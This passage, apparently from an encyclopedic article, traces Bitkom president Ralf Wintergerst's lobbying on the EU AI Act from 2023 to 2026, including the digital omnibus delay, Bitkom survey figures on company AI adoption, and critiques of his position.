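On the day of Parliament's vote, Wintergerst's predecessor Achim Berg warned that the act must not become an "AI prevention act". According to Bitkom (2023), Berg supported the risk-based approach but feared it would become absurd if almost half of all applications were classed as high-risk. He also wanted a definition of AI narrow enough to exclude ordinary software, and workable rules for generative AI, which had played only a minor part in the Commission's 2021 draft.

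Wintergerst took over this position almost unchanged, including the style of the slogan. On 9 October 2023, when German chancellor Olaf Scholz met French president Emmanuel Macron, Wintergerst said that AI regulation must not become an "AI blockade". In his statement, which Bitkom published as *AI Act* (2023), he asked both governments to defend the risk-based approach and prevent rules that duplicated or contradicted labour and product safety law. He argued that treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk would drive the industry out of the EU. He also argued that regulating the underlying models separately, and making their providers liable for applications that others build on them, would put the development and use of such models in Europe in serious doubt.

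He got half of what he wanted, since the final act does not class all general-purpose AI as high-risk but does regulate the providers of the models separately.

### Applying the law, 2024

Germany hesitated for weeks before it accepted the compromise on the EU's AI Act on 30 January 2024. Wintergerst responded in a statement from Bitkom (2024) that approval could improve the legal certainty companies urgently needed, but that this would depend on how the authorities applied the act. He said they should always weigh the opportunities of AI alongside its risks.

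Three days later, Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, was more critical. She said in *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024) that the act in its current form would hardly bring more legal certainty. Like Wintergerst, she thought much depended on the member states. But the statement also criticized the compromise itself, especially its "rigid" requirements for general-purpose models, which Wintergerst had not mentioned.

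On 13 March, as Parliament prepared to approve the act, Wintergerst told the German government not to repeat the mistakes of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He meant national rules so tight that companies have no room to innovate. Bitkom's *Beim AI Act sind noch viele Fragen offen* (2024) also quotes him warning against a patchwork of national rules in Europe. By then he no longer argued against separate duties for general-purpose models, but asked the EU's new AI Office to keep those duties practical and light on bureaucracy.

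When the member states gave the AI Act their final approval in May, Wintergerst called for room for AI innovations "that serve people" and for a German implementing law soon, according to Bitkom's *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde* (2024). The act applies directly in Germany, but national law has to determine who enforces it. On 31 July, the day before the act came into force, he called in a Bitkom statement (2024) for a central national authority, clear responsibilities among the other bodies involved, and enough staff and money for all of them. He also wanted practical help and supervised test environments for small companies and startups. His demand for well-staffed regulators fits his main complaint, because an understaffed authority answers questions late and leaves companies uncertain.

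Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities, and that September Wintergerst was still asking for a contact point at federal level.

### The digital omnibus

In September 2025 he also called for a delay of at least two years for the high-risk duties. According to Euro Security's *German Bitkom* (2025), an English version of Bitkom's press release, he saw a risk of "a complete halt to innovation in the high-risk AI sector" because the technical standards were missing. The act sets general requirements, for example on risk management and data quality, and standards bodies turn them into specifications that a company can follow and test. Without these, a manufacturer does not know what will count as meeting a requirement. He also wanted more flexible requirements for medical devices and machinery, which already have to pass safety checks under other laws.

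Bitkom had been lobbying for changes to the AI Act since at least June 2025, when it sent the Bundestag a 19-page paper. The Lobbyregister entry *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2025) describes the aim as an innovation-friendly and practical simplification of the act.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), it would have moved the high-risk duties for areas such as recruitment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for those covering regulated products. The longer delay was 16 months, less than Wintergerst had asked for.

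He called the package "not sufficient". In the statement from Bitkom (2025), he said that it moved in the right direction but did not go far, and that many of its corrections were cosmetic. He wanted a fundamental revision of the GDPR. On the AI Act, he said it was still unclear how the rules could suit sectors such as industry, health care and finance.

The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents AI companies, welcomed the draft more warmly on the same day. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, called it a first ray of hope for AI companies in Europe. KI Bundesverband (2025) said the draft met several of the association's long-standing demands, including the delay.

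Parliament, the Commission and the member states agreed on the AI part of the package on the night of 6–7 May 2026. They delayed the high-risk duties and spared machinery makers duplicate checks and paperwork. Dehmel, not Wintergerst, responded in the statement from Bitkom (2026). She called the deal a good signal for industrial AI, but regretted that medical devices and radio equipment did not get the same relief as machinery. She also wanted more time for the transparency duties on generative AI, because the official guidance would appear only shortly before the duties took effect.

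### Dependence on foreign AI

In 2026 Wintergerst spoke more about whose AI German companies use. He had already said in September 2025 that Germany had to provide AI, not just use it. In March 2026 he added in Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) that the contest was not only about the best language model, and that Germany should use AI where its economy is strong, for example in manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and medical technology.

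His most direct statement came on 9 September 2026, when he said in Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) that anyone who wanted digital sovereignty had to give European providers a chance. He argued that many tasks do not need the largest and newest model, and that smaller, specialised systems are cheaper and offer European companies an opening. The statement came with figures from a survey of German companies. Of those that used AI, 76 percent used ChatGPT, 35 percent Microsoft Copilot and 28 percent Google's Gemini, all higher than a year earlier. Only 2 percent used the Chinese model DeepSeek, and none reported using models from Mistral, the leading European provider.

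Companies' wishes differ sharply from their behaviour. In 2025, 93 percent said they would prefer AI from Germany and 51 percent AI from the United States. Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the German figure had risen to 96 percent and the American one had fallen. Stating a preference does not commit a company to anything, and Wintergerst said in 2025 that German providers would succeed only if they matched foreign ones on performance and price. In his appeal, he also does not ask for limits on American products, which would be hard for an association whose members include Microsoft and Google.

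### The case for his position

Wintergerst accepts that AI needs rules and that dangerous uses need strict ones. He argues that German companies have to adopt AI to stay competitive, and that unclear or duplicate duties will slow them down most in the fields where Germany has the most to gain. For instance, a maker of medical devices already proves the safety of its products under one law and may have to do so again under another. A large corporation can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small manufacturer may decide to leave AI out of its products.

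He relies mainly on Bitkom's annual AI survey, which Bitkom's own polling company, Bitkom Research, conducts by telephone among companies in Germany with at least 20 employees. The survey covered 604 companies in July and August 2025 and 603 in the same months of 2026. Bitkom describes the surveys as representative.

| Share of companies | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 20% | 36% | 57% |
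| Say AI is not an issue for them | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Call AI the most important technology of the future | 73% | 81% | 91% |
| See AI as an opportunity for their own company | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| Believe companies without AI have no future | 48% | 51% | 61% |
| See more disadvantages than advantages in the AI Act | – | 56% | about 67% |

In 2025 Wintergerst called the rise in the share of companies using AI to 36 percent a breakthrough. The newest figures, from Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), show that for the first time a majority of companies use AI. Schäfer's *Bitkom-Umfrage* reports that two thirds of these users say AI has improved their competitive position, and 45 percent say it has contributed measurably to their success. These are the companies' own assessments, and managers who have just bought a technology have a reason to rate it favorably.

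Independent surveys confirm the rise. The Munich-based ifo Institute found that 13.3 percent of companies used AI in 2023, shortly after Wintergerst took office (ifo Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Use at 13.3% of Companies in Germany* (2023)). The share was 41 percent in 2025 and 54.5 percent in 2026, as osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business Sector* reports. Use is lower when very small businesses are included. In the 2025 panel of the IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, 24 percent of establishments used generative AI and 67 percent did not (IAB's *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026)).

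Bitkom's own figures support him less well on jobs. He said in 2025 that AI would change occupations and eliminate some, but that Germany would have more work than people to do it. At the time, 20 percent of companies expected AI to reduce their workforce. In March 2026, 19 percent of companies using AI said they had already cut jobs because of it. By September, almost half of all companies expected a slight fall in employment within two years, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH* (2026). Companies that already use AI fear deep cuts much less often than those that do not.

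### Do legal duties hold companies back?

The surveys show that companies dislike the AI Act. In 2026, 89 percent of companies affected by the law, or still checking whether they were, expected a high or very high administrative burden. In 2025, 37 percent of all companies surveyed wanted a ten-year halt to new AI rules. But an expected burden is weaker evidence than a project abandoned because of the law, and the published results don't include a count of such projects.

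The timing does not suggest that the act has held back AI use in general. ZEW's *AI Adoption Stagnates in German Companies* found that use rose only from 11 percent in 2021 to 12 percent in 2023, before the act became law. After it came into force, use nearly tripled in Bitkom's survey. Better and cheaper models probably explain most of this, and use might have grown faster still without the act. The high-risk duties, which worry Wintergerst most, had not yet applied, so the growth is little evidence of their effect. Most companies use AI for customer enquiries and marketing, where the act imposes few requirements.

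Only some of the obstacles that companies name are legal. Among companies that do not use AI, 85 percent lack technical know-how and 66 percent cite legal hurdles or uncertainty. Among those that do, data protection is the most common obstacle, cited by 66 percent, while 56 percent cite legal uncertainty. This supports Wintergerst's criticism of the GDPR better than his criticism of the AI Act. It also suggests that training would lead more companies to adopt AI than another change to the act would.

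Some companies may also overestimate what the act requires of them. Those that expect it to affect them, or are still checking, report running two high-risk systems on average, which is surprisingly many given how companies mostly use AI. If they are overcounting, clear guidance would help them more than weaker rules. Wintergerst has asked for such guidance since 2024.

Supporters of strict rules argue that people will accept AI only if they can trust it. Bitkom shares the aim of strengthening trust in principle, and Dehmel said in a February 2024 statement that the association had backed this goal, and thereby the use of AI, since 2021. The two sides disagree about how much protection this requires. During the negotiations, civil rights groups such as AlgorithmWatch in Berlin pushed for stricter rules, including a full ban on face recognition in public places.

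The same disagreement came up at the federal government's digital summit in November 2026. Kai Dittmann of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF) told Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, that the summit was almost entirely about AI and left too little room for other questions, such as whether people's privacy is safe when they deal with an authority. Dittmann was criticising the summit rather than Wintergerst, but his objection also applies to Wintergerst's statements, which discuss companies at length and rarely mention the people AI systems make decisions about.

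In a population survey by Bitkom, only 11 percent of Germans had no worries about AI, up from 5 percent a year earlier. False information was the most common worry. Among companies that use AI, 42 percent name a lack of acceptance by their staff as an obstacle. Neither result shows that the AI Act makes people trust AI more.

Training offers a little evidence that legal duties can help. In 2025 Wintergerst reminded companies that the EU AI Act obliged those using AI to train their staff. At the time, about 54 percent of companies offered AI training to at least some employees. A year later, seven in ten were investing in it. AI use grew at the same time, so the duty was probably only one reason for the increase.

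### Does delay help?

German business largely agreed with Wintergerst that the high-risk duties should take effect later. In February 2026, Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) and BDI (2026) asked the EU to decide on the new dates separately and quickly. The BDI, where Wintergerst is a vice-president, warned that the omnibus might otherwise add complexity instead of reducing it.

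Until the change became law, the old date of 2 August 2026 remained binding, so companies had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed. Those that prepared early spent money that slower competitors could put off spending. The postponement also means that people whom an AI system rejects for a job or a university place have to wait longer for the act's protection.

The KI Bundesverband, which had warned in January 2024 that the act's failure would do damage, saw no contradiction in wanting the law and welcoming more time to comply with it. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, proposed a further remedy, a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from later liability and penalties if they followed defined standards. This would address legal uncertainty directly, but it too would work only once the standards exist.

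So far, the delay has not reassured companies. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, carried out two to three months after the May agreement, a larger share of companies saw mainly disadvantages in the act than in 2025. About a third were still checking whether it affected them, roughly as many as a year before. The extra time will help only if the standards arrive before the new deadlines.

### Severe risks from advanced AI

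The dangers of AI that Wintergerst describes are mainly economic, and he does not appear to have spoken publicly about loss of control over advanced AI or other catastrophic risks. In 2025 he said the biggest danger for companies was ignoring AI. In September 2026 he said that companies that see AI as the decisive technology also fear it will put them out of business. The day before, dpa-AFX had run a report with a headline about American AI bosses favouring slower development.

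Bitkom's practical guide to liability for AI errors, which it announced in *Wer haftet, wenn KI einen Fehler macht?* (2026), covers wrong forecasts, faulty payments and automated decisions with expensive consequences.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk in its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Wintergerst opposed separate rules for such models in October 2023, citing Europe's competitiveness, and did not discuss whether the models could be dangerous.
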